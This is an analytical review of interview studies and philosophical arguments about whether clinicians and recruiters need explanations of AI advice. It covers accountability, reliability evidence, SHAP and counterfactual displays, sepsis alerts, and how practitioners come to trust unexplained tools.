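*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews with 42 American physicians, half in psychiatry and half in family medicine. One psychiatrist asked about AI recommendations, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" A family doctor imagined a case in which a tool flags a patient as a suicide risk, the doctor talks to the patient and judges that there is no immediate danger, and the patient then dies by suicide. An explanation could help this doctor if it showed that the alert was based on something the conversation had ruled out, but it could hurt him in court if it proved that the screen had listed a warning sign he dismissed.

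The risk of blame doesn't always give practitioners a reason to want more explanation. One British GP would have felt comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for the tool's mistakes, which would protect him whether or not he understood the advice. *Who moved my scan?*, a paper on early users of healthcare AI, suggests that clinicians who now prefer accuracy to explainability may change their minds as liability rules develop. If so, practitioners' answers about trust depend partly on the law where they work.

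Practitioners may also want an explanation so that they can justify a decision to the person it affects, which is a different task from avoiding blame. Ochmann, Zilker and Laumer (2021), in *The evaluation of the black box problem for AI-based recommendations*, interviewed 21 experts in Germany about AI that helps to select job applicants. Nine worked in recruiting, seven in AI, and five in law or data protection. One wanted users to be able to query the system when it had filtered out a candidate. Ochmann and colleagues point out that poor explanations of how a firm selects applicants can lead to accusations of discrimination and legal consequences. An overall accuracy figure does not explain why a particular applicant was rejected. Neither does an audit, although it could show whether the system disadvantages women in general.

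Ochmann and colleagues propose that the black box problem matters more when employers require recruiters to follow the system's advice than when recruiters may ignore it. This is plausible, because recruiters who must follow the advice may carry responsibility without having a choice. But it is still a hypothesis, and it comes from interviews that asked directly about the black box problem, mostly with people who already worked with AI. One interviewee felt uncomfortable with advice he couldn't understand but thought it might still be useful if he could check it independently, for example with an assessment centre. Another said that working with an AI whose workings he didn't understand would take "a lot of trust". He was treating trust as a substitute for understanding, which is the reverse of the claim that understanding has to come first.

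Doctors can also justify their decisions by citing AI advice that comes with no explanation. One American family doctor would show patients that "the computer says it's worried" to persuade them to accept more tests.

### Keeping one's skill and standing

Sixteen of the 20 British interviewees thought that an AI tool could teach clinicians something, especially when its output was unexpected. One GP wanted to see which factors had produced a recommendation so that he could learn from them. But an American family doctor feared that trainees who got used to AI in a teaching clinic would later struggle in a rural practice without it. Explanations might help these trainees if they read them, but practising diagnosis without the AI would address the danger more directly.

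Professional status is harder to study as a motive, since few professionals will tell an interviewer that they want an explanation in order to protect it. Half of the British interviewees doubted that AI could match their skill at picking up cues, and handling cases outside the guidelines was a point of professional pride. An interviewee in the recruiting study insisted that a human must make the final decision. Wu and colleagues interpret clinicians' wish for explanations when they disagree with an algorithm as a way of "negotiating authority" with it. That may be right, although the clinician they quote said only that he would want to know why the AI had rated the risk differently.

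### The argument from accountability

The most serious of these reasons is that professionals have to answer for what they do. As an argument, it runs:

1. A professional must be able to answer for a decision.
2. Nobody can answer for a decision whose grounds they cannot give.
3. Unexplained advice supplies no grounds.
4. So a professional may not rest a decision on unexplained advice.

The conclusion is a norm, not a description of what professionals do.

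Few people dispute that clinicians remain accountable when they use AI. The physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* maintained that accountability stays with them, even when they do not fully control how an AI system works. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* objects that it seems unfair to hold clinicians liable for harm that results from black-box output. One could conclude from this either that clinicians should not use black boxes or that somebody else should share the liability.

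A practitioner can be responsible for a decision without guaranteeing its result. Blackman and Veerapen stress that good decisions can have bad outcomes, and that a clinician is culpable only if the way she made the decision fell below the standard of care.

The second premise is convincing only if "grounds" can include evidence that a method works, without an account of how it produced a particular result. A nurse who acts on a high lactate result probably can't describe how the analyser measured it, but she can say that the laboratory checks its analysers. A doctor who prescribes lithium as a mood stabiliser can't say exactly why it works, but can point to evidence that it does. One of Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees would trust the face software, as they would a new heart drug, if a good randomised trial showed that it worked. Another trusted a stethoscope after nearly 40 years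 of using one, but added that a clinician should have "a reasonable idea how it's working".

Professionals also rely on colleagues' opinions, and one interviewee in the rare-disease study observed that "many clinical experts are black boxes too". He added that trainees can hardly explain their diagnoses. The comparison is fair up to a point, but doctors can't question a risk score by itself as they can a colleague. A colleague's first answer may be a poor account of her thinking, but a doctor can ask whether she noticed the rash, and she may change her mind.

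Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, compare AI with MRI scanners, which physicians use responsibly without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare AI with clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence. But a guideline states which patients it covers and what to do for them, so a doctor can see when it doesn't apply. The fact that doctors follow recommendations with little evidence behind them also doesn't show that they should.

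### Can reliability be a ground?

The third premise is the most controversial. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They identify Alex London as the leading opponent of this requirement and Luciano Floridi as its leading supporter. Floridi would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

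London argued in 2019, according to Blackman and Veerapen, that doctors often have to act without a sound theory of why a treatment works, and that rigorous tests of a treatment are frequently more dependable than the theory behind it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. The surgeons could have explained their choice to any patient or court, but the explanation was a bad reason to operate. London adds that choosing a less accurate system puts patients at risk, even when the aim is clarity.

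Durán and Jongsma also treat reliability as a ground. They apply to medical AI a theory called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had set out for computer simulations. It holds that a person is justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma's example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a particular dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

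- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

A person can have all of this evidence without following how any single dose was calculated. However, the theory includes no threshold for how reliable a system must be, and being right "most of the time" would be far too low a standard for chemotherapy.

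Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't provide the missing grounds. Suppose a second program produces a heat map of the areas in a skin image that influenced a diagnosis. The second program is opaque too, so the doctor needs a reason to trust that the heat map represents the first program correctly, and a further explanation would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against treating post-hoc explanations as proof, but it is much weaker against an interpretable model such as the Centor score, which needs no second program.

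They also write that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note this tension and ask how the two claims fit together.

Other critics of black boxes appeal to evidence-based medicine. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that, without explainability, nobody can verify that a decision is based on a correct reading of the guidelines and literature. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can appraise how developers built and tested a system, much as she would a drug trial. Their reply works if developers publish enough information for her to do this.

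Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that explainability can never improve the best achievable performance. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm cannot outperform the best algorithm overall. This is true but proves little, because the two might perform equally well and developers don't search the whole set. The argument also doesn't apply to post-hoc explanations, which leave the original model unchanged.

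### When reliability does not carry over

A system that is reliable on average can be unreliable for a particular patient. If it is right half the time for a group that makes up 5% of all patients, and 92% of the time for everyone else, it will still score about 90% overall. Blackman and Veerapen suggest that a clinician can compare her patient's age or ethnicity with the training data. That would help if the developers recorded who belonged to the neglected group.

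A model can also be reliable in one hospital and less reliable in another. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. Durán and Jongsma themselves acknowledge that IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Explaining individual outputs would not have solved the lighting problem, and testing the system in the hospital where staff will use it seems the better remedy.

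Validation can also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that correctly treats unclear scans as more worrying when the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system keeps overstating the severity of cancers in that area. Some patients then have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to detect because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. But an explanation might reveal this problem sooner. If it listed the patient's postcode as a main factor, a local doctor who knew that the factory had closed could question the result.

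For rare diseases, the evidence of reliability may not exist. The data scientist in Hallowell and colleagues' study said that methods have to work with fewer than 50 patients, which lowers confidence in the results. Geneticists can often compensate by confirming a suggestion with a molecular test. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations become critical in poorer countries, where confirmatory tests and specialist opinions are often unavailable. However, explanations are probably a weaker check than a confirmatory test, because they depend on the same data as the advice.

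These cases support a narrower principle than the third premise, that a professional may not base a decision on advice when she has neither the reasons for it nor current evidence that the system works for patients and settings like hers. The premise as it stands is too strong, because a professional can also state and defend good, relevant evidence of reliability as a ground for her decision. Many systems will fail even the narrower test because local evidence is lacking, and practitioners who ask for an explanation may be reacting to that lack.

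### Which reasons need an account of the single output

| Reason for wanting an explanation | What the single output would have to show | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Checking fit with the case | Which facts drove the advice | A description of the patients on whom developers tested the system |
| Catching bad or missing data | This patient's data, with dates | A list of what the system never considers |
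| Resolving disagreement | Reasons to compare with one's own | A second test, or the track record in similar disputes |
| Answering an individual's complaint | Why this person got this result | Audits for discrimination, though only in part |
| Avoiding blame | Nothing, if the rules on liability are clear | Liability rules and proof of validation |
| Keeping skill | Reasons to learn from | Practice without the AI |
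| Keeping standing | Nothing, if the practitioner can refuse | A real right to decide |

Informed consent mostly requires evidence about the system as a whole. Blackman and Veerapen note that patients agree to treatment on the basis of its risks and benefits, and routinely do so for illnesses whose cause nobody knows. Véliz and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may assume that the patient would accept more pain for a longer life, and neither patient nor doctor can see that assumption. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system rank several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. This would help, but the ranking would still reflect somebody's view of what matters most. The patient needs to know what goals the developers gave the system, which are the same for every user.

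Blackman and Veerapen go further, arguing that clinicians don't need explanations of individual treatment recommendations either. They reason that a clinician who has other information can weigh it alongside the black box's output, while one who has none couldn't judge an explanation anyway. This leaves out the clinician who knows something but not enough, such as the local doctor who has heard that the factory closed but would never have guessed that the postcode affected the diagnosis. Their conclusion also applies only where a human makes the decision, and they find the case against fully autonomous black boxes compelling. A recruiter whose employer requires her to accept the system's shortlist is formally a human decision-maker, but she can't weigh its output against anything else.

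## What makes an explanation good enough for a practitioner?

A practitioner who gets AI advice about a patient might ask which facts influenced it, what would have changed it, what happened to similar patients, how certain the advice is, or whether the system is suitable for this kind of patient. Designers have a different kind of explanation for each question. Feature attributions, which answer the first, are probably the most popular.

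### A feature attribution, worked through

For data such as blood values, the usual method for explaining predictions is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) explains that SHAP gives each input a number, and that adding all these numbers to the average prediction gives exactly the prediction for the patient.

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate within a day, using only lactate and breathing. The figures are invented:

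| Lactate | Breathing | Model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10% |
| High | Normal | 20% |
| Normal | Fast | 10% |
| High | Fast | 50% |

A typical patient has normal values and a risk of 10%, while the patient in front of the nurse has high lactate, fast breathing and a risk of 50%. (Starting from one typical patient instead of an average keeps the sums short.) To divide the 40-point difference, SHAP changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. If lactate changes first, it adds 10 points and fast breathing then adds 30. If breathing changes first, it adds nothing and lactate then adds 40. On average, lactate adds 25 points and breathing adds 15, so the nurse sees:

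10% (typical patient) + 25 (high lactate) + 15 (fast breathing) = 50%

The sum is correct but easy to misread. If the laboratory reports that it mixed up two samples and this patient's lactate is normal, the nurse might subtract 25 points and conclude that the risk is 25%. But the model would now give 10%, because fast breathing raises its estimate only when lactate is also high. The split also depends on which patients are used for comparison. If the typical patient on this ward already breathes fast, lactate gets all 40 points and breathing gets none, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

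The display also leaves out the model's confidence, its accuracy at this level of risk, and whether lowering the lactate would help. It omits anything the model never received, such as the fact that the patient has just climbed the stairs.

### How practitioners received attributions

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other clinicians about a prototype that warns of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Participants saw one patient's risk explained in three ways: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a short rule. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the colours and the quick overview, and ten said the chart matched their clinical view. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", but a brief explanation usually resolved such confusion. Participants also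 wanted the normal range beside each value and the trend over time, since a steep rise can matter more than a single reading.

The ranking may partly reflect format rather than the kind of explanation, because only SHAP came as a chart. One cardiologist said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text". In their study of nurses and physicians, Brown and colleagues drew their counterfactuals as graphs too, and attributions still had the strongest effects on trust and understanding. But their attributions also showed more of the patient's data, with five to seven inputs compared with an average of about four for the other two types.

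The 11 Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed also tended to prefer attributions, but the simplicity that made the charts easy to read bothered some of them. One asked, "is it really then that simple?" An experienced doctor may doubt that five bars can account for a decision she finds difficult.

Attributions seem to do worse with images, where they are usually heat maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which ten radiologists reading prostate scans rated such maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Seven radiologists in another study responded well to concept-based explanations, which describe the model's reasoning in terms of features that doctors use, such as anatomical landmarks.

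### When two methods give different reasons

Different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, and Rahman and colleagues asked their 14 Australian intensive care clinicians about this. They showed the clinicians each method's top three factors for two patients. In both cases, a model had correctly predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that the hospital's early-warning score would trigger an alarm. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm first, and the other method did not list it. For the second, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

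This bothered the clinicians less than one might expect. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". A senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Their view is reasonable when the alert only means "go and look at this patient". It would be less reasonable if the system recommended a drug, because the right drug might depend on the reasons.

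Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tolerate such discrepancies as long as the prediction is accurate. But a nurse at the bedside doesn't yet know whether the alert is accurate, and a strange explanation may be one of the few warnings she gets that it isn't. The study couldn't test whether clinicians would notice such a warning, because both of its predictions were correct.

### Counterfactuals and rules

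A program produces a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the patient's data that would move the prediction across a threshold. One of Röber and colleagues' interviewees complained that looking at a counterfactual means looking at another patient, and asked why it should be that one. The complaint is literally accurate for Brown and colleagues' method, which takes the changed values from other patients' records.

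Haas and colleagues showed three counterfactuals as rows of a table, and six of the 15 participants mistook the rows for measurements of one patient over time. Seven found the table slow or too complex. Still, 12 said something positive about its effect on their trust, compared with 11 for SHAP. The participants seem to have ranked the explanations largely by convenience rather than by how much they trusted the predictions.

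The most serious disagreement was about treatment. One cardiologist thought the table "shows which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Another warned that it could lead someone to give a transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment. An internist pointed out that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A cardiologist called one suggested sodium level, 155, "incompatible with life". That is an exaggeration, but the level is well above normal and no doctor would aim for it. A doctor needs separate evidence that a change which lowers the model's estimate is possible and would also help the patient.

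The rule Haas and colleagues tested used just two blood values. Ten participants thought it too simple or obvious, and the internist said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." But two people ranked it first, and others thought it would suit a general practitioner or a doctor working outside their specialty. These doctors may not know a rule that a cardiologist finds obvious.

### Similar past cases

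Some systems search an archive for the cases most like the current one and show them with their outcomes. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, describes these cases as precedents that can help with rare or complex conditions.

A prototype network makes the comparison part of the model itself. It learns typical patches of image for each diagnosis and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. The formula in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* is:

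similarity = e^(−d²)

Here d is the distance between a patch and a prototype in the model's internal representation. A perfect match scores 1, a distance of 1 gives about 0.37, and a distance of 2 gives about 0.02. Since these scores determine the prediction, the prototypes on the screen are part of the calculation, unlike a heat map added afterwards.

The radiologist can see that the model matched two patches but not why it treated them as similar. Röber and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tonekaboni and others, who concluded from interviews with ten clinicians that examples were less helpful than attributions, partly because patients who seem alike can have very different outcomes. Radiologists have been more positive when the examples resembled what they look for. Six radiologists who diagnosed lung nodules with *Proto-Caps*, a system that shows prototypes along with scores for features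 of the nodule, said that its explanations matched their diagnostic criteria, although the explanations also made its wrong predictions more persuasive. With another system, described in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists generally found the prototypes of harmless breast lesions more clinically meaningful than those of cancers, which is a weakness in a system whose main purpose is to find cancer.

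### Uncertainty, and how five psychologists came to trust a model

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) studied a display built around uncertainty. Their participants were five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online therapy clinic. The model, PrISM, uses questionnaires and background information to estimate which of four conditions a person needs treatment for: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

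PrISM runs each patient's data through its network 100 times, switching off a random 5% of the network each time. If the 100 results are close together, the prediction is fairly certain. The screen shows the results as violin plots, shapes that bulge where many results fall. The position of the bulge gives the probability, and the spread gives the uncertainty. The psychologists kept confusing the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but could read the plots. One looked for "this big round shape", and another said a case whose shapes overlapped too much should go to the team for review.

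The spread shows how much the results vary when parts of the network are missing. A narrow shape doesn't mean the model is right, because a model can be consistently wrong. The spread also can't reflect information the model never received, which was the psychologists' main worry.

The psychologists examined four invented patients, first judging each case from the record and then looking at PrISM's prediction and explanation. Kelly and colleagues describe the development of their trust as a sequence:

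1. **Sense-making.** The psychologists compared the model's reasons with their own. The screen ranked features for and against each treatment and grouped answers into scores for questionnaires that they already used. With a man who feared bridges and heights, many of them were puzzled because all his total scores were low. The explanation pointed to his answer that he had a phobia, and one psychologist said, "Oh, didn't see that."
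2. **Risk appraisal.** They considered what the model might be missing. All five were concerned that it could not read what applicants write in their own words, which can reveal suicide risk or show that the clinic is the wrong place for them.
3. **Conditional reliance.** They would let the model send clear cases to an interview, provided that it took account of suicide risk, but would not let it make a diagnosis. One had fewer ethical doubts as long as the model "confirms and does not reject".

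The last condition still carries a risk. Another psychologist pointed out that an applicant might open up for an hour in an interview and then be rejected for something already in the application.

The sequence probably came partly from the interview, although Kelly and colleagues suggest that it emerged from free use of the tool and was not imposed. Their interview guide moved from first impressions to uncertainty, then to the explanation, and only then to trust and evidence of reliability. The case of the man with the phobia is stronger evidence because it shows an explanation leading professionals to a fact they had missed and could check at once.

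### Information about the whole system

About half of Röber and colleagues' interviewees brought up the model's training data, validation or sample size without being asked. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this kind of information and is based on interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts who develop or introduce systems for healthcare.

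The clinicians wanted to know whose data the developers had used, how many patients there were and who had been left out. One gave the example of a model that doesn't apply to pregnant women, a limit that doctors could easily forget in daily practice. They also wanted usable performance figures. Developers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. One clinician said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still not be good if its balance between missed cases and false alarms is wrong for the question at hand. The figures for the San Diego sepsis alert, which caught 80% of cases with about one alert in five correct, are closer to what this clinician wanted.

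The interviewees compared three ready-made formats for describing an AI model. They preferred the first page of Model Facts, a summary for clinicians modelled on the fact boxes that come with medicines. That page left out the size of the training data and the list of excluded patients, which were both in a longer checklist for academic papers. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected their preferences.

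The same team reanalysed these interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). This time, they found that clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on an output and how much weight to give it, while the AI experts emphasised performance measures and technical settings. The contrast is plausible but may be overstated, because in the first analysis clinicians also asked for performance measures, and one of the experts criticised developers for chasing a high AUC.

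Some clinicians made up for missing guidance by experimenting. One would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the advice changed. This let her test a counterfactual that no standard display would have included. The method is risky, because if the model already accounts for fitness through other inputs, the doctor counts it twice, with no warning on the screen.

### When HIV clinicians wanted an explanation

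Wu and colleagues conclude that the 16 HIV care staff in their study most often wanted explanations when a prediction differed from their own judgement. The published quotations offer only limited support for this. Only the clinician already mentioned said he would open the explanation if he disagreed with the prediction. Another participant wanted to know how the tool calculated risk in general and said she would probably trust it more if she understood. Others wanted explanations so that they could decide what to do, whether or not they agreed with the prediction.

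The study could not settle the matter by observation, because participants had no real predictions to disagree with. The risk levels on the mock-up were illustrations that the model had not calculated for the patients shown, and the researchers told participants so.

The explanations came from LIME, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Participants saw its raw output, including the names of database variables. They rated the tool's usability at 4.33 out of 5 but its decision support and explainability at 3.83, the theme on which their opinions varied most.

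Above all, practitioners wanted explanations they could act on. One clinician, who could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load, said, "a risk needs an intervention". Like the colleague who would have worked on transport first, he imagined a 67% risk of treatment failure divided into shares for different factors, so that a social worker could look for housing if homelessness was one of them. Even if the shares did identify causes, removing a factor might change the risk by much more or less than its share, as in the worked example. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of 21 qualitative studies, also found that clinicians valued being able to explore the effects of possible treatments.

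### What practitioners want, and where their wishes conflict

Similar wishes come up across these studies, and each has a cost:

| Wish | Example | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| It fits clinical reasoning | Familiar questionnaire scores in PrISM | It may hide an unfamiliar reason that the model really used |
| It is short | A bar chart that takes seconds to read | Interactions and limits disappear |
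| Detail is available on request | SHAP first, counterfactuals one click away | Busy staff may never click |
| It is honest about uncertainty | Violin plots | There is more to interpret, and a narrow shape can reassure wrongly |
| It leads to an action | Finding housing for a patient | Users may mistake a correlation for a cause |

Letting users ask for more detail eases the conflict between brevity and completeness, and eight of Haas and colleagues' participants favoured some combination of explanations. Better layout can't resolve the conflict in the first row, between an explanation that fits what the user believes and one that describes what the model did.

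Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk mainly because someone ordered a blood test at 3 a.m., which staff tend to do when they are worried. A faithful explanation would list the time of the test, while an unfaithful one might list fast breathing and low blood pressure, which are common in the same patients. Most doctors would find the unfaithful explanation more convincing, but only the faithful one would show them that the rating partly reflects the staff's worry, and that the model may therefore miss a patient nobody has worried about yet.

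Practitioners favour convincing explanations. Twelve of the 14 participants in Rahman and colleagues' study linked trust to agreement with their own thinking. One doctor preferred the second of the two explanation methods because "it fits with my ground truth". In the first case, that method missed the vital sign behind the alarm, though it is unclear from the quotation which case the doctor meant. Even an explanation that names the right vital sign may not be faithful, because the model might have relied on something else. Developers who choose explanations by user satisfaction could therefore end up with less faithful ones, and language models make this easier because they can write a plausible reason for almost anything.

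Agreement can also be weak evidence that the advice is right. One of the Danish psychologists said that PrISM "thinks the same way as a Screener does". Its developers trained it on the treatments that psychologists at the same clinic had chosen, so it learned to reproduce their decisions, including any habitual mistakes. Another psychologist trusted the model more because it agreed with them, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

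The two aims are compatible when developers build the model from parts that practitioners recognise. For example, the questionnaire scores on PrISM's screen are steps in its actual calculation. Haas and colleagues recommend models that people can interpret directly, where these are feasible, because their explanations are generally more faithful. Even then, an explanation needs to be able to show practitioners something they didn't expect. The psychologists learned most from PrISM when it pointed to an answer they had overlooked.

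### Seniority, time and task

Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior clinicians need explanations more than senior ones, who rely on their own judgement and consult explanations mainly when the output surprises them. Only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, so this is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding. If it is correct, the clinicians who most need an explanation are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

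Differences between jobs may matter as much. In Brown and colleagues' study, after using the explanations, physicians rated them as more important than nurses did. Among the HIV staff, those who prescribed treatment cared most about how the model reached its prediction, while those who coordinated care wanted pictures to show patients.

Practitioners can only use explanations they have time to read. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians thought aloud as they looked at explanations of whether patients needed hospital care. Each spent an average of about 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and more than 30 on one from AraucanaXAI, a competing method. Over 20 alerts, the difference adds up to more than four minutes. Seven of the intensive care clinicians wanted explanations to be simple, concise or optional, and one senior nurse, while suggesting how to display them, stopped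 to ask, "well even do you want the explanation?"

The right amount of detail also depends on the decision. A cardiologist in the German study thought SHAP might be enough for routine follow-ups, but that complex decisions might call for counterfactuals. A senior intensive care doctor would trust a tool to list the patients he should see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose. He can check the list by going to see the patients.

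## When do practitioners rely on AI they cannot explain?

In interviews, some practitioners appear to trust AI systems whose advice they cannot explain, which would mean that explainability is not a strict precondition for trust. Some of the clearest examples come from two American hospitals that introduced sepsis alerts before 2020.

### Two sepsis alerts

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who had used an alert called TREWS for at least six months. None of them fully understood the machine learning behind it. Some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had. The interviewees' limited understanding didn't bother them much, and they did not expect understanding the system's logic in a particular case to change their decisions. One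 physician thought it was enough to know that TREWS was a machine learning tool and "does data mining".

The clinicians trusted TREWS, a sepsis alert, because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, heard colleagues or a head of department recommend it, and read about how its developers had tested it. All of them preferred it to the previous alert, which had kept prompting one doctor to order another lactate test after he had ruled out sepsis. But that alert set a low standard. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of patients flagged by similar rules had sepsis, while clinicians at five hospitals confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

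TREWS did offer an explanation, however. Its page listed the patient's measurements and starred the most important ones, which the system identified by replacing each value with the population average and measuring how much the risk changed. Clinicians had little time to explore this information. The study therefore shows that people can trust a system while making little use of its explanations, but not that they would have trusted TREWS if it had given none. A doctor may find it reassuring that the reasons are available even if she seldom reads them. The study also has commercial ties to Bayesian Health, a company it lists among its affiliations. Suchi Saria, one of the researchers, discloses a leadership position and equity in the company in a later paper, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026).

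Sepsis Watch, the system at Duke, comes closer to a true black box. It sorted emergency patients into four coloured risk groups, and a rapid response nurse then reviewed the charts of those at high risk and phoned the emergency physician. The eight nurses and seven physicians interviewed for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* said they lacked the knowledge to assess whether the model was valid. The nurses still trusted it, which is the best evidence in these studies against treating explainability as a strict precondition for trust. The example is a little weaker because three of the eight nurses had helped to develop the programme. Nurses also used the score to decide which patients to review, but often waited for more information to appear in a patient's record before they felt confident enough to phone.

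### Heart tracings and chest X-rays

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 clinicians in England about software that reads electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Most said they did not necessarily need to understand how an algorithm reached its decision as long as it was highly accurate. The paper concludes that explainability is "valued but not essential". An emergency doctor went further: "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less". The finding is more credible because the researchers were developing an explainable algorithm and had some reason to hope for the opposite answer.

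But the clinicians were talking about future AI. They mostly distrusted the ECG software they already had, calling it "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had learned during training to ignore it. A junior doctor described being terrified when a machine reported a serious heart attack that the doctor could not find on the tracing. The clinicians predicted that they would rely on a system they couldn't explain if somebody guaranteed its accuracy, but none of them already relied on an accurate system of that kind, and no real system comes with that guarantee.

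Whether the clinicians in the study by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues wanted explainability depends on how it is defined. The study used a very demanding definition, the ability to fully comprehend every step by which an algorithm produces its output. The clinicians liked tracings with the abnormal parts marked in colour, and one said the highlighting "automatically adds weight" to the conclusion. A coloured tracing is an explanation by most definitions, so these clinicians were rejecting a full account of the computation and asking for a short visual one.

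In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore about Lunit INSIGHT CXR, an AI tool in use there that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. If the tool classifies an X-ray as normal, the doctor can act on the result immediately, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. X-rays classified as abnormal go to a radiologist the same day. One doctor wanted the tool to meet "the same standards applied to it as any investigation", and asked for its sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays it detects), its specificity (the share of normal X-rays it classifies as normal) and the gold standard used to measure both. Doctors also became more confident in the tool when its results matched their own readings or the radiologists'.

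The tool came with a heat map, which doctors found useful for locating a single abnormality but less useful on difficult X-rays. One doctor said he was left puzzled when "the whole heat map lights up". The doctors seem to have valued the radiologist's review most. They felt safe using the AI because a specialist would read every X-ray anyway, and one thought it would be quite unfair to remove that second reading and leave all the responsibility with the family doctor.

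### Track record

Watching a system get things right is probably the most defensible substitute for an explanation, since a good record can in principle justify relying on it. But individual practitioners see only a small and uneven part of that record.

At Duke, one nurse trusted Sepsis Watch partly because many patients who came up to her intensive care unit had first appeared on it. Patients who triggered false alarms and then recovered would rarely have reached her unit. An emergency physician remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, and many false alarms for patients with lung disease. They may both have remembered correctly, since they had seen different patients, and this could explain part of the gap in trust between nurses and physicians. Several physicians asked to hear about cases that they had missed and the model had caught,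 which they were least likely to notice themselves.

Even a practitioner who learns whether every alert was right may see too few alerts to judge a system's accuracy. Of 20 alerts, usually between 4 and 11 will be right if the system is right 38% of the time, and between 1 and 7 if it is right 20% of the time. A doctor who has seen five correct alerts out of 20 therefore can't tell which of these systems she has, although one is right nearly twice as often as the other.

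Rare errors take even longer to notice. If a doctor has seen 100 X-rays that the AI called normal, and all of them proved normal, she can be 95% confident only that the tool's error rate is below about 3%. One of the Singapore doctors ordered about two chest X-rays a day, and the AI called 30% of the clinic's X-rays normal. At that rate, he would need about eight months of working days to see 100 "normal" results. The whole clinic had 177 in ten weeks, so its doctors could learn much faster if somebody collected the results and shared them.

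People may also fail to learn from the results they see. Digital Health Insights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which medical professionals judged a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly sorted the patients by how sensitive they were to the treatment. Even when the results contradicted the AI, the professionals tended to trust it over their own analysis. A track record protects practitioners only if they can assess it without assuming that the system is right.

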